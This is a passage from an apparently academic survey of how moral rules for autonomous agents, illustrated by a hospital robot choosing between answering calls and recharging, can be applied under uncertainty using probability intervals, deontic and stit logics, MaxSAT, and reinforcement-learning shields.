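The first condition holds on the new ward but fails in the running example, where the robot knows that the probability is 0.1. The third condition also holds on the new ward if an unanswered emergency is unacceptable and a stranded robot is acceptable. The second is harder to assess. The robot guarantees a loss of at most 10 by answering, and could at best save those 10 by charging. This seems a small gain to give up for a single call. But if the robot answers every call, it will often be stranded, and a hospital with one robot might care a great deal about that.

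Requiring outcomes to be realistic excludes the one-in-a-million emergency, but it brings back a probability threshold. Someone has to decide how unlikely an outcome must be before the robot may ignore it, and the ignored risks will again add up over many calls.

### A range of probabilities

An agent often knows roughly how likely an emergency is, but not its exact probability. Suppose the staff of the new ward know only that the probability p of an emergency is between 0.02 and 0.2, and that trivial tasks are twice as common as medium ones. As before, the expected loss is 100p for charging, 10 × ⅔(1 − p) for answering and 5p + (1 − p) for paging a nearby nurse. Paging a distant nurse has an expected loss of 95p + (1 − p). Each formula is linear in p, so its highest and lowest values are at the ends of the range.

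| Option | Expected loss at p = 0.02 | Expected loss at p = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | 6.53 | 5.33 |
| Charge | 2.00 | 20.00 |
| Page, nurse near | 1.08 | 1.80 |
| Page, nurse far | 2.88 | 19.80 |

The range includes values on both sides of 0.0625, the point above which answering is better than charging, so the robot cannot simply minimise expected loss. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for such cases:

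- Unanimous: an option is permissible if it is best for every probability in the range.
- Permissive: an option is permissible if it is best for at least one probability in the range.
- Undominated: an option is permissible unless some other single option is better for every probability in the range.
- Cautious: an option is permissible if its highest expected loss is as low as possible.

| Rule | Nurse near | Nurse far |
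|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | {Page} | ∅ |
| Permissive | {Page} | {Answer, Charge} |
| Undominated | {Page} | {Answer, Charge, Page} |
| Cautious | {Page} | {Answer} |

When the nurse is near, all four rules select paging, because it has the lowest expected loss at every probability in the range. The robot therefore doesn't need an exact probability, just as it doesn't need to know the exact state of the world when the same actions are permissible in every possible state.

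The case of the distant nurse is more difficult. Here the unanimous and permissive rules have the same weaknesses as the intersection and union rules for world states. The unanimous rule permits no action, and the permissive rule permits both answering and charging. The undominated rule even permits paging the distant nurse, which is not the best option for any probability in the range. Paging has a lower expected loss than answering when p is below about 0.056, and a lower one than charging when p is above about 0.167, so neither alternative is better than paging across the whole range.

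A robot that uses the permissive rule still has to choose between answering and charging. In the framework of Baum and colleagues, it would then consider its ordinary goal. With the utilities from the original calculation, answering is worth 96p − 16 and charging is worth 0, so charging is better whenever p is below one sixth. Most of the range is below one sixth, so the robot would probably charge.

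The cautious rule gives the right verdict in both cases. It is also less extreme than considering only the worst possible loss. If the staff could say that p was between 0 and 0.06, the expected loss would be at most 6 for charging and up to 6.67 for answering, so the robot would charge. However, a small change in the ends of the range can change the robot's choice. If the upper limit were 0.07, charging could have an expected loss of 7, and the robot would answer.

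Staff may not be able to set these limits so precisely. Kolker and colleagues' program accepts verbal estimates, which it interprets using a scale that Sherman Kent devised for intelligence reports. On this scale, "almost certainly not" means 7%, give or take 5 percentage points. If a nurse says that a call is almost certainly not an emergency, p is between 0.02 and 0.12, a range that again spans 0.0625. Under the cautious rule, the robot should answer, since charging has an expected loss of up to 12.

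### Agent programs with probability intervals

Ranges also arise when the agent knows each probability but not how the events are related. An example is two calls, each with a 0.1 chance of being an emergency, from patients who may share an infection. Dix, Nanni and Subrahmanian (1999), in *Probabilistic Agent Programs*, let the designer state what is known about such connections. If nothing is known and the two probabilities are x and y, the probability that both events occur lies in the interval

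[max(0, x + y − 1), min(x, y)].

The probability that both calls are emergencies lies between 0 and 0.1. The chance that at least one is an emergency is 0.2 minus this probability, so it lies between 0.1 and 0.2. The robot can use the cautious rule with this range without assuming that the calls are independent.

An agent program is a set of rules about which actions are permitted, forbidden or obligatory. Dix and colleagues attach a probability interval to the conditions of a rule. In their example, a surveillance agent sends a warning if it is at least 70% likely that a vehicle has a certain type of gun turret, unless another rule forbids the warning. These rules resemble Speith's subjective principles, except that the agent's estimate can also be an interval. A rule then applies only if the estimated interval lies entirely within the interval the rule specifies.

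When the evidence is inconclusive, it matters whether the designer writes a prohibition or a permission. Suppose a hospital wants the robot to stay available when there is at least a 5% chance that both calls are emergencies, and the robot's estimate of that probability is the interval [0, 0.1]. A rule that forbids charging when the probability lies in [0.05, 1] does not apply, because the estimate is only partly inside that interval, so the robot is not forbidden to charge. A rule that permits charging when the probability lies in [0, 0.05] does not apply for the same reason, so the robot has no permission to charge. A designer who wants a cautious robot should therefore make risky actions depend on explicit permission.

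Dix and colleagues are much stricter about an action's preconditions, the facts that must hold for the agent to be able to perform it. In the main version of their theory, an action can be permitted or obligatory only if its preconditions are certain, though it can be prohibited without that certainty. The running example meets this requirement because the robot knows that it has enough energy to answer. But if its battery were old and the robot were only 99% sure of reaching the patient, it would be neither obliged nor permitted to go, even if it knew that the patient was dying.

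Requiring an agent to be certain of an action's preconditions may be sensible for software that could corrupt its own data by attempting an impossible operation, but on a hospital ward, a 99% chance of reaching a dying patient is a strong reason to set off. Dix and colleagues also give a version of the theory that lets an agent act without this certainty, but they show that it is much harder to compute.

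### A bound on the probability of harm

Someone still has to supply the range of probabilities. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) instead uses data to derive an upper limit on the probability of harm. The agent has several theories of how the world works, and each gives a probability that a proposed action will cause harm. One theory is right, but the agent doesn't know which. If it averages the probabilities, the wrong theories can outweigh the right one. If it always uses the highest probability, it will never underestimate the danger, but one absurd theory can then block every action.

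Their method consults only the credible members:

1. Start with a prior probability for each theory and update it as data arrive.
2. Rank the theories from most to least probable.
3. Keep a theory if its probability is at least a fraction α of the total probability of that theory and all those ranked above it.
4. Take the highest probability of harm that any remaining theory gives for the action, and reject the action if this exceeds a limit C.

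They prove that if α is smaller than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true probability of harm never exceeds the one calculated in step 4, for any action at any time. The data need not be independent, which matters because what an agent observes usually depends on its earlier actions.

Suppose the robot has three theories, in which emergencies make up 2%, 10% and 20% of calls, and that after some weeks their probabilities are 0.7, 0.25 and 0.05. The average chance of an emergency is 0.049, which is below 0.0625, so the robot would charge if it minimised its expected loss. If it instead filters the theories with α = 0.1, the robot keeps the 10% theory, because 0.25 is more than 0.1 × 0.95, and drops the 20% theory, because 0.05 is less than 0.1 × 1. The highest remaining chance of an emergency is 10%, so if the limit C is 5%, the robot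 may not leave to charge.

The guarantee requires a smaller α. If the three theories began with equal probabilities and the hospital wants 95% confidence, α has to be below 0.05 × ⅓ ≈ 0.017. The 20% theory is then kept, and the bound doubles. The method doesn't need the exact probability of an emergency, but its guarantee requires a list of theories that includes the true one and a prior that gives it reasonable weight.

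Bengio and colleagues tested the method on a simulated game in which an agent repeatedly chooses among ten actions with unknown rewards. Any reward above a certain size causes an explosion that ends the game, so the agent's goal conflicts with its safety. Over 10,000 games, a very small α made the agent reject almost every action, which kept it safe but earned it little. With α close to 1, it rarely rejected anything and often exploded. For values in between, the method did slightly better or slightly worse than averaging the theories. The theoretical guarantee holds, but in this game it was hard to benefit from it without excessive caution. Bengio and colleagues list over-caution as an open problem, as well as how to compute the probabilities of theories for any realistic agent.

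When the method rejects every action, the game ends. The hospital robot would also have no permissible action if "harm" meant violating any principle. Across the three theories, charging violates the rescue principle with a probability of up to 0.2, and answering violates the battery principle with a probability of up to ⅔ × 0.98 ≈ 0.65. Both maximums exceed C = 0.05, so the robot could do neither.

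The method works better with a narrower definition of harm, in which a patient dies for lack of timely help. Answering then passes and charging fails. Paging passes only if the nurse is near enough to help, so the method returns {Answer, Page} when the nurse is near and {Answer} when the nurse is too far away. It returns a set of permissible actions, as a deontic filter should, and distinguishes the two cases without a full table of losses. But the designer has already made the most important comparison by deciding that a stranded robot doesn't count as harm.

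The limit also applies to one action at a time, so risk accumulates over repeated actions, as it does with other fixed thresholds. Bengio and colleagues calculate that an agent in the game that takes a 10% risk in each of 25 rounds has a 93% chance of exploding.

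## Deontic logics with knowledge and belief

Each lifting rule so far is a calculation that ends in a choice. A logic lets us write such a rule in a formal language, with statements such as "the robot ought to answer", "the robot knows that it ought to answer" and "if the robot cannot rule out an emergency, it must not charge". A computer can then check which statements follow from others. Before installing the robot, a hospital could find out whether two rules conflict, or whether the robot could have an obligation without knowing it.

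### Ideal worlds

Standard deontic logic, the best-known system, adds an operator O to ordinary propositional logic. O*p*, read "it ought to be that *p*", is true if *p* is true in every ideal world. Three principles govern the operator. If O(*p* → *q*) and O*p* are true, then O*q* is true. Nothing is both obligatory and forbidden. Every logical truth is obligatory.

This language cannot represent what an agent knows. A second operator, K, can be added to do this, where K*p* is true if *p* is true in every member of Ω_θ. The robot ought to answer in ω_E and ought to charge in ω_T, so it knows neither that it ought to answer nor that it ought to charge. The enlarged language can also express two of the simple lifting rules. An option passes the intersection rule exactly when the robot knows that the option is permissible, and passes the union rule exactly when the robot does not know that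 the option is impermissible.

The combination therefore has the same weaknesses as those rules. When a nurse is next door, the robot should page the nurse, but those rules forbid paging in all three world states, so the robot knows that paging is forbidden. The "ought" itself has to depend on what the agent knows, and placing a knowledge operator beside an "ought" that depends only on the facts does not achieve this.

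Standard deontic logic also copes badly with second-best duties, which a robot with a limited battery will often have. Claßen and Delgrande, in *Dyadic Obligations over Complex Actions as Deontic Constraints in the Situation Calculus*, discuss a well-known example about a murderer who ought at least to murder gently. A version for the ward has the same structure:

1. The robot ought not to leave a dying patient.
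2. If the robot leaves a dying patient, it ought to call a nurse and leave.
3. The robot leaves a dying patient.

Together, 2 and 3 imply that the robot ought to call a nurse and leave. Calling a nurse and leaving implies leaving, so the robot ought to leave, which contradicts 1. The usual repair is to use conditional obligations and rank worlds from better to worse, instead of dividing them into ideal worlds and the rest. Worlds where the robot calls a nurse and leaves are then better than worlds where it leaves without calling one, but this doesn't determine whether it ought to leave.

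Claßen and Delgrande apply this idea to actions. They use the situation calculus, a formalism for reasoning about change in which a situation is the sequence of actions that led to it. A constraint δ ⇒ γ means that an agent committed to course of action δ ought to follow course of action γ. These constraints rank the situations the agent could reach, and the agent plans towards the best of them. Claßen and Delgrande count "not eating a pizza" as any other single action that the agent could take next. If it could instead connect any two situations that eating a pizza does not connect, then travelling back to the initial situation would be a way of not eating a pizza.

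Their approach is attractive partly because a designer can translate the constraints into an ordinary action theory, which existing planning software can use without new reasoning methods. But the constraints link one course of action to another, not a state of knowledge to an action, so a designer would have to represent the robot's uncertainty about the call in some other way.

### What Speith takes from deontic logic

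In Chapter 7 of the dissertation, Speith considers standard deontic logic as one of three ways to write principles. It is appealing because people usually express norms as permissions and prohibitions. The rescue principle, for example, becomes "if the task has high priority and the robot has enough energy, then O(Answer)". Speith restricts the language to statements about whether it is permissible to perform or omit an option, joined by "and" and "or".

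Even this small language has problems with "or". In Ross's paradox, someone who ought to post a letter also ought to post it or burn it, because posting it implies posting it or burning it. A principle that permits "answering or charging" is also ambiguous. It could mean that each option is permissible, or that only one is, without settling which. Speith concludes that these problems seem to require abandoning the approach, at least within the original framework.

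The chapter then rebuilds the framework in stit ("sees to it that") logic. Time branches in this logic, so many histories, or complete courses of events, pass through each moment. An agent's choice rules out some of these histories but rarely leaves only one. The agent sees to it that *p* if *p* is true in every history that its choice leaves open. A robot that answers a call might see to it that the patient has company, but not that the patient survives, because the resuscitation fails in some of the remaining histories. Speith prefers stit logic because it represents choices directly and logicians have already studied it thoroughly.

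In this version, the principles mark the histories that break them with a violation constant, *v*. An agent α ought to see to it that *p* if failing to do so always means seeing to a violation:

□(¬[α]*p* → [α]*v*),

where [α]*p* means that α sees to it that *p*, and □ means "in every history that passes through this moment". The principles themselves are formulas of CTL*, a logic of time that engineers use to verify programs. There is a separate count of violations for each rank of principles, so the ranking survives the translation.

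Speith admits that marking a model in this way is not computationally feasible, since infinitely many histories can pass through a moment. A more important problem for uncertainty is that none of the operators uses the system's probabilities for what the world will do next, although the models contain them, and the language has no operator for knowledge. The robot's obligations are therefore the same whether the chance of an emergency is 0.1 or 0.9. This logic restates the filter for known world states but does not extend it to knowledge states.

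### Oughts that depend on what the agent knows

Speith builds on the work of John Horty, who defined obligation in stit logic by comparing actions. Each history has a value. One action dominates another if it is at least as good whatever the other agents do, and the reverse does not hold. An action is optimal if no other action dominates it, and the agent ought to see to it that *p* if every optimal action guarantees *p*.

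This definition works poorly when the agent does not know which moment it is in. Suppose a coin has landed heads under a cup and an agent can bet on heads or tails. Betting on heads is optimal, so under this definition the agent ought to do it, though it has no way of knowing this. It seems harsh to hold the agent responsible for failing to do so. In *Epistemic Oughts in Stit Semantics* (2019), Horty discusses puzzles about coin flips and introduces a second kind of obligation that takes the agent's knowledge into account.

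In *A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility*, Ramírez Abarca and Broersen (2021) use a version of this idea that they call the subjective ought. One action now dominates another only if it is at least as good at every moment the agent cannot distinguish from the actual one. In the coin case, neither bet dominates the other, so the agent has no subjective obligation to make either.

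The subjective ought removes the unfair obligation but often leaves the agent with no obligation at all. For the hospital robot, answering is better in ω_E and charging is better in ω_T, so neither dominates and the robot has no subjective obligation to choose either. Adding the option of paging a nurse does not create an obligation, whether the nurse is near or far. Paging is better than answering for a trivial task and better than charging in an emergency, but worse than each of them in some other world state.

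Ramírez Abarca and Broersen therefore add a third kind, the doxastic ought, which depends on the agent's beliefs. They measure beliefs by probabilities and calculate the expected value of each action L:

EU(L) = Σ μ(h | what the agent knows) · Value(h),

where the sum runs over the histories in which the agent performs L, or its equivalent, at any moment it cannot rule out, and μ gives the agent's probabilities. The agent doxastically ought to see to it that *p* if every action with the highest expected value guarantees *p* at all of those moments. If the value of each history is minus the moral loss from the nurse example, the robot doxastically ought to do whatever has the lowest expected loss, which is to page a nearby nurse but to answer if the nurse is far away.

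Their own example comes from the 1982 film *The Verdict*. A patient needs urgent surgery, and the anaesthetic is deadly for anyone who has eaten in the past eight hours. The patient ate an hour before admission, but the chart is wrong, so the doctor gives the anaesthetic and the patient dies. Giving it is worth 1 if the patient has not eaten and −1 otherwise, while withholding it is worth 0 either way. If the doctor is 90% sure that the patient has not eaten, giving it has an expected value of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Objectively, she ought to have withheld the anaesthetic. Subjectively, she had no obligation to give or withhold it, because neither action dominates the other. Doxastically, she ought to have given it, and Ramírez Abarca and Broersen think this is a good reason to excuse her.

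The three kinds of obligation can therefore differ, and the logic has an operator for each. This would suit the hospital, because staff may want to record both that the robot failed a patient and that it made the right choice given its evidence. In this logic, an agent that doxastically ought to do something also knows that it ought to and is able to do it knowingly. The robot could therefore not breach a doxastic obligation that it had no way to discover.

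A designer should treat the formula for expected value with caution, because it can rank an action below an alternative that is never better. This can happen because what the agent knows includes its own choice, so the probabilities may differ from one action to another. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen describe a variant in which the doctor subjectively ought to give the anaesthetic but doxastically ought to withhold it. Suppose giving it is worth 2 and withholding it 1 if the patient has not eaten, and both are worth 0 otherwise. Giving it is never worse. But if the doctor's probability that the patient has not eaten is 0.1 conditional on giving the anaesthetic and 0.9 conditional on withholding it, the expected value is 0.2 for giving it and 0.9 for withholding it.

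This could happen to a robot that learned its probabilities from its own records. If it had mostly answered calls that turned out to be trivial, it might treat its decision to answer as evidence that the current call was trivial too. A designer can avoid this by giving each task the same probability under every option.

### Comparing actions after an update

Cignarale (2026), in *From Actions to Obligations*, develops Deontic Action Model Logic, which also compares actions by expected value but puts the actions themselves into the language. The agent simulates each available action before choosing:

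1. Begin with the worlds that the agent cannot tell apart. Each world w includes a possible result of acting as well as the hidden facts, and has a number f(w) for how desirable it is.
2. For each action α, keep only the worlds that satisfy its precondition, which are those compatible with performing α.
3. Take the average of f over the worlds that remain and that the agent still considers possible.
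4. Compare the averages.

The main operator is O(α | *p*), which Cignarale reads as "the agent ought to perform α under the assumption that *p*". The formula is true if the agent can perform α, *p* is true afterwards, and no other available action has a higher average.

In the miners case there are six worlds, one for each combination of the miners' location and the number who survive (ten, nine or none). Blocking shaft A leaves two worlds, one with ten survivors and one with none, for an average of 5. Blocking shaft B also averages 5, while blocking neither averages 9, so the rescuers ought to block neither shaft.

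The phrase "under the assumption that" is slightly misleading, because the averages do not change when the assumption does. O(block A | the miners are in A) is false because blocking A still has an average of only 5, even though blocking A would be best if the miners were there. To express that, one has to add a separate step in which the rescuers learn where the miners are, and then evaluate their obligations again. The language can describe such steps, which is its main advantage over the simpler logics.

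In a second example, a patient is allergic to drug *d*, which cures almost everyone without the allergy and nobody with it. Drug *d′* cures 40% of patients in either group. Alice must choose the drug but doesn't know about the allergy. Her colleague Bethany does. On Alice's information, *d* averages (100 + 0)/2 = 50 and *d′* averages 40, so she ought to give *d*. If Bethany tells her about the allergy, *d* drops to 0 and Alice ought to give *d′*. Cignarale expresses Bethany's duty by putting one operator inside another: Bethany ought to inform Alice, under the assumption that Alice then ought to give *d′* and knows about the allergy. A hospital could use the same form to describe a nurse's duty to tell the robot about an emergency.

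The averages alone do not give Bethany this duty, however, because they are the same whether she speaks or stays silent. In both cases she considers two results possible, one in which Alice gives *d* and one in which Alice gives *d′*, so the average is (0 + 40)/2 = 20. The logic does not assume that Alice will do what she ought to do, so only the condition after the bar distinguishes speaking from staying silent.

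A more serious restriction is that all the worlds an agent considers possible count as equally likely. With one world for each task, the robot's average loss is 3.3 for answering and 33.3 for charging, so it answers. If the designer instead divides tidying up into Speith's 25 combinations of energy use and duration, there are 27 worlds. The average loss is then 250/27 ≈ 9.3 for answering and 100/27 ≈ 3.7 for charging, so the robot charges. The most-probable-world rule was similarly sensitive to the designer's description.

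Cignarale plans to add probabilities in future work. For now, a designer can imitate them by copying each world in proportion to its probability. In the nurse example, one copy of the emergency, three of the medium task and six of the trivial task reproduce the expected losses exactly. The method is clumsy for rare outcomes, since an emergency with a probability of one in a million would require a million worlds.

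The paper also presents axioms and a proof that they are sound (they yield only true conclusions) and complete (they yield all true conclusions). At least one axiom is wrong as printed. It implies O(α | not *p*) whenever the agent can perform α and O(α | *p*) is false. For example, the rescuers can block shaft A, and O(block A | the miners are in A) is false because blocking A is not the best action. The axiom then implies that they ought to block A under the assumption that the miners are not there, which is also false by the paper's definition. Another axiom, which moves the knowledge operator outside the obligation, fails when an action's precondition holds in only some of the worlds that the agent considers possible.

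The first error is easy to correct by requiring that the agent ought to perform α, not merely that it can. The operator's definition is unaffected, so the verdicts in the examples do not depend on the faulty axioms. But a program that reasoned with the printed axioms could derive obligations that the robot does not have.

### Minimising violations

Engesser and Ciabattoni have the agent consider the worst case for each decision. They reject averages because the possibilities an agent cannot exclude need not be equally likely. They keep the logic simple. A norm has the form "*x* is obligatory given *p*" or "*x* is forbidden given *p*", where *x* is a single action or fact, or another obligation or prohibition. Since *x* cannot contain "or", Ross's paradox does not arise. The logic also allows the same action to be both obligatory and forbidden without contradiction, so a dilemma does not make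 the whole set of norms useless.

The condition *p* can refer to the agent's beliefs, so a designer can distinguish two rules for an autonomous car: "do not move right if you believe that a cyclist is there" and "do not move right if you cannot rule out a cyclist". If the car has no information about whether a cyclist is there, only the second rule forbids it to move right.

Each norm has a weight, and the agent chooses the decision with the smallest total weight of violated norms. The objective total is calculated from the facts, and the subjective total is the highest total in any situation compatible with the agent's beliefs. For example, an emergency vehicle is approaching a car from behind, and the car cannot detect whether there is a cyclist to its right. Failing to make way has weight 1, and moving right when a cyclist is there has weight 2. Staying put is subjectively optimal because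 its total is 1, while moving right could have a total of 2. If there is no cyclist, moving right is objectively optimal because it violates no norms.

The hospital robot fits the same pattern. Its decisions are Answer, Charge and Page, with a constraint that it must choose exactly one. The nurse example gives the norms and their weights:

| The robot must not ... | if ... | Weight |
|---|---|---|
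| charge | the call is an emergency | 100 |
| answer | the task is trivial | 10 |
| page | the call is an emergency and the nurse is near | 5 |
| page | the call is an emergency and the nurse is far | 95 |
| page | the call is not an emergency | 1 |

The robot knows where the nurse is but has no belief about whether the call is an emergency or the task trivial. The worst-case loss is 10 for answering, 100 for charging, 5 for paging a nearby nurse and 95 for paging a distant one. The norms restate the loss table, with one norm for each positive entry, so the robot makes the same choice as under the worst-case rule. It pages the nurse if the nurse is near and otherwise answers. Like that rule, the method ignores how unlikely an emergency is.

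### When the two perspectives agree

Engesser and Ciabattoni prove that the subjective and objective totals are equal for every decision if a problem meets three conditions:

- It is decision-sound: the agent has at least one possible decision, and every possible decision is consistent with the facts, the norms and the agent's beliefs.
- It is local: the condition of each norm refers only to the agent's own beliefs. The agent also has a definite belief about whether each norm exists, and about whatever the norm requires or forbids, unless that is something it decides itself.
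- It is truthful: whatever the agent believes about the fixed facts is correct.

The designer makes the robot's problem local by replacing "the call is an emergency" with "the robot cannot rule out an emergency" and changing the other conditions in the same way. The robot can check these conditions by looking at its own beliefs, so it no longer has to consider a worst case.

Locality resembles the limiting case of the deontic filter, in which every principle that might be decisive applies in all possible world states. In both cases the agent's information settles which rules apply. But the limiting case depends on what the robot knows about the ward, while locality depends on how the designer writes the norms. A robot that knows it faces an emergency is in the limiting case for the rescue principle, but "answer if the call is an emergency" is not a local norm until the designer rewrites it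 as "answer if you believe that the call is an emergency". Conversely, the theorem holds for a robot with local norms even if the robot knows nothing about the call.

The theorem therefore achieves less than it seems to. Engesser and Ciabattoni apply it to a second version of the car example, with norms about what the car believes. There is no cyclist, but the car cannot rule one out. Staying put is now optimal from both perspectives, whereas under the original norms moving right was objectively optimal in this situation. The perspectives agree because the designer changed the objective standard to one about the car's beliefs, although the car has learned nothing about the road. On the ward, a robot that answers a trivial call and strands itself could likewise count as having done what was objectively optimal.

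This is a reasonable way to write norms for a machine, and it is close to Speith's subjective principles. However, the designer must still decide what the robot should do when it is uncertain.

### The robot as a MaxSAT problem

Locality has a clear computational benefit. Engesser and Ciabattoni show how to translate any decision-sound, local problem into weighted partial MaxSAT, a variant of the satisfiability problem. Such a problem has hard clauses and weighted soft clauses. A solver looks for a solution that satisfies all the hard clauses and minimizes the total weight of the soft clauses it violates.

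Suppose the nurse is near and the robot cannot rule out any of the three tasks. After the program replaces each belief condition by "true" or "false" and simplifies, the problem is:

- Hard: exactly one of Answer, Charge and Page.
- Soft: not Charge (100), not Answer (10), not Page (5), not Page (1).

The best solution is Page, with a cost of 6. If the nurse is far away, Page has a cost of 95 + 1 = 96, so the best solution is Answer, with a cost of 10.

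Paging a nearby nurse carries a penalty of 6 here, up from 5 in the earlier version. A call cannot be both an emergency and a lesser task, but the robot may be unable to rule out either one, so paging now violates both norms about paging and their weights are added. This is harmless here, but it would matter if the hospital replaced the norm about trivial tasks with eleven norms of weight 10, one for each kind of chore. Answering would then carry a penalty of 110, and the robot would page even a distant nurse, at a penalty of 96. A worst-case rule applied to the loss table would still give answering a penalty of 10.

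The translation takes polynomial time, so it slows only moderately as the norms grow in number and length. Solving the resulting problem can still take very long in the worst case, since MaxSAT is at least as hard as SAT. Engesser and Ciabattoni have not yet implemented the method. The translation also does not cover non-local norms, for which the program may have to compare many possible situations.

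For the logic without beliefs, they prove that checking whether a set of statements is consistent is NP-complete, which is no harder than in ordinary propositional logic. They conjecture that adding beliefs makes the problem PSPACE-complete, which is probably much harder. For the stit logic with probabilities, Ramírez Abarca and Broersen show that the axioms are sound and complete and that a program can always decide in finite time whether a formula is a theorem.

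### Where the verdicts come from

A designer cannot tell from these results which way of comparing actions is right. Each logic has a choice rule built into its meaning of "ought", and that rule largely determines what the robot does. In the last column of the table, an emergency now has a probability of only 0.001, while medium and trivial tasks stay in the ratio 1 to 2.

| "Ought" | Choice rule | Nurse near | Nurse far | Nurse far, emergency 0.001 |
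|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective (stit) | No other action dominates | No obligation | No obligation | No obligation |
| Doxastic (stit) | Highest expected value | Page | Answer | Charge |
| Cignarale, one world per task | Highest plain average | Page | Answer | Answer |
| Engesser and Ciabattoni | Smallest worst-case total | Page | Answer | Answer |

Only the doxastic ought takes the lower probability into account, and it requires a probability for every task and a value for every outcome. The other two systems that give a verdict also need values or weights. The designer therefore has to decide how bad an unanswered emergency is compared with a stranded robot before any of the three can produce one. If the weights are wrong, a solver will prove that the robot ought to take the wrong action.

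The proof systems also do not calculate which action has the highest average value. In the stit logic, formulas can express that an agent ought to answer a call, but not that an emergency has probability 0.1 or that missing one has value −100. Belief in this logic means certainty, so a robot that is 90% sure that a call is not an emergency does not "believe" it. In Deontic Action Model Logic, a single symbol stands for the whole claim that an action has the highest average value. A theorem prover can work out what follows if answering is optimal, but another program has to show that it is. Engesser and Ciabattoni's translation comes closer to a complete procedure, because the solver adds up the weights itself.

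The logics seem most useful for checking a set of norms in advance. The liveness axiom guarantees a permissible option in every world state, but a robot needs one in every knowledge state. With local norms and only three decisions, a designer can use a SAT solver to check whether any consistent combination of beliefs makes all three decisions violate a norm. For the robot's norms, the solver would quickly find one, because a robot that can rule out neither an emergency nor a trivial task violates a norm whatever it does. The designer could then apply the norm against answering only when the robot has ruled out an emergency. Answering would violate no norm while the robot considers an emergency possible, and charging would violate none once it has ruled one out. The solver would confirm that every consistent combination of beliefs leaves the robot an acceptable decision, but this robot would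 soon be stranded, like one with lexical weights.

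## Filters in agents that observe and learn

A solver can check a robot's norms before the robot starts working. Once it does, it has to form beliefs from sensors and patients' calls, and it may also be learning how to act by trial and error. Since 2024, Kevin Baum and others at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence have built the deontic filter into learning agents. The filter in these agents relies on their observations, which can be wrong.

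### Reinforcement learning and shields

In reinforcement learning, an agent repeatedly observes a state, performs an action and receives a reward, and it gradually learns which actions bring the most reward in the long run. The usual model is a Markov decision process. It consists of states, actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, a reward for each step, and a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less. The agent looks for a policy, a rule that assigns an action to every state, with the highest expected value of

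Σ γ^t · R_t,

where R_t is the reward at step t. Reward plays the part that utility played for the hospital robot.

A pre-shield removes disallowed actions before the agent chooses, so the agent sees only the permitted ones. A post-shield acts after the agent chooses and replaces a disallowed choice, for instance with the next action on the agent's list of preferences. The deontic filter is a pre-shield.

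Emery Neufeld, Ezio Bartocci, Agata Ciabattoni and Guido Governatori introduced an early moral shield, the "normative supervisor", in 2021. It is a post-shield with a fixed set of norms, which designers write beforehand in a defeasible deontic logic, where some norms can override others. A theorem prover works out which actions comply. The first test was a "vegan" version of the arcade game Pac-Man, in which Pac-Man must not eat ghosts. In *Acting for the Right Reasons* (2024), Baum, Dargasz and colleagues instead wanted an agent that could acquire its rules from criticism.

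### Two reasons at a bridge

In their example, an agent has to carry a parcel across a narrow bridge over a river as fast as it can. People wander about and sometimes fall into the river, and they drown after a while unless the agent pulls them out. If the agent steps onto a square of the bridge where someone is standing, that person falls in. The agent can move in four directions, stay idle or pull someone out of a neighbouring square.

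The shield works in five steps:

1. Each state has labels for the morally relevant facts. B means that someone is on the bridge, and D that someone is drowning.
2. The agent has default rules, which link a fact to a type of action that the fact is a reason for. Here they are B → Wait and D → Rescue. Some rules may rank above others.
3. For each type of action, the designer supplies the single actions that could begin it. If the actions that could begin two types do not overlap, the agent adds "not both" to its background facts.
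4. The agent derives its obligations from the rules, the labels and these background facts.
5. The shield keeps only the actions that could begin every obligatory type of action.

The fourth step uses John Horty's default logic. A scenario is a set of rules that the agent might accept. A rule is triggered if its condition follows from the facts. It is conflicted if the accepted rules imply that its conclusion is false, and defeated if a higher-ranked triggered rule excludes its conclusion. The binding rules are those that are triggered and neither conflicted nor defeated. A scenario S is proper if

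S = Binding(S),

so that the rules the agent accepts are exactly the ones that bind it once it accepts them.

Suppose the agent is just north of the bridge, someone is on the bridge, and someone else is drowning beyond it. A rescue can begin only with a move down, onto the bridge. Waiting can begin only with one of the other actions, so the agent cannot do both. If D → Rescue ranks above B → Wait, it defeats that rule, and the only proper scenario contains just the rescue rule. The shield then removes every action except the move down, so the agent moves onto the bridge and pushes the person there into the water. If the agent has not yet learned a ranking, each rule forms a proper scenario by itself, and the agent picks one of the two scenarios at random.

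This gives the shield liveness without a separate axiom. If no action satisfied every rule in a scenario, the background facts would include the agent's inability to satisfy them all. Every rule in that scenario would then be conflicted, so the scenario would not be proper. At least one proper scenario always exists, because any largest consistent set of triggered, undefeated rules is one. In a dilemma, the shield follows one side and so avoids the empty set that Speith's intersection of equally ranked principles could produce.

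Horty's definition of defeat causes a smaller problem, similar to the one that arises when the hard filter stops at the first conflict. Suppose a robot has three rules, in descending order of priority: go to a dying patient, bring another patient water, and do not wake a sleeper. It cannot go to both patients. Going to the thirsty patient would wake the sleeper, and so would taking one of the two routes to the dying patient. The first rule defeats the second, but the second is still triggered, so under Horty's definition it still defeats the third. The shield therefore allows the robot to take the route that wakes the sleeper, although the other route to the dying patient would satisfy both the first and third rules.

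### Correction by a moral judge

The agent starts with no rules. A moral judge, who could be a person or a program, watches it and objects when it violates an obligation. The objection names what the agent should have done and the fact that required it, such as "rescue, because someone was drowning". If the agent lacks the rule D → Rescue, where D means that someone is drowning, it adds it. It then ranks this rule above every rule it was following at the time.

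Baum, Dargasz and colleagues argue that people find it natural to criticise in this way. Saying what a robot should have done is easier than writing a complete list of principles. However, the agent learns about drowning only by ignoring someone who is drowning, so a hospital would want to teach it in a simulation.

The update can also change more rankings than the judge intended. If the agent was waiting for someone to cross and also following a rule against disturbing people on the shore, the correction ranks rescue above both rules, though the judge may have compared it with only one. If two judges disagree, their corrections can rank each of two rules above the other. The first version therefore needs consistent feedback from the judge.

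### What the agent did in tests

Lisa Dargasz built and tested such an agent in a master's thesis, *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*. The agent separates moral goals, such as rescuing someone, from moral constraints, such as not pushing anyone. When a goal binds the agent, a neural network trained only for rescues takes control. When only constraints bind it, the agent tries to make its delivery while a post-shield filters its moves. Another network estimates whether each move would push someone off the bridge, and the shield blocks any move whose estimate exceeds 0.8.

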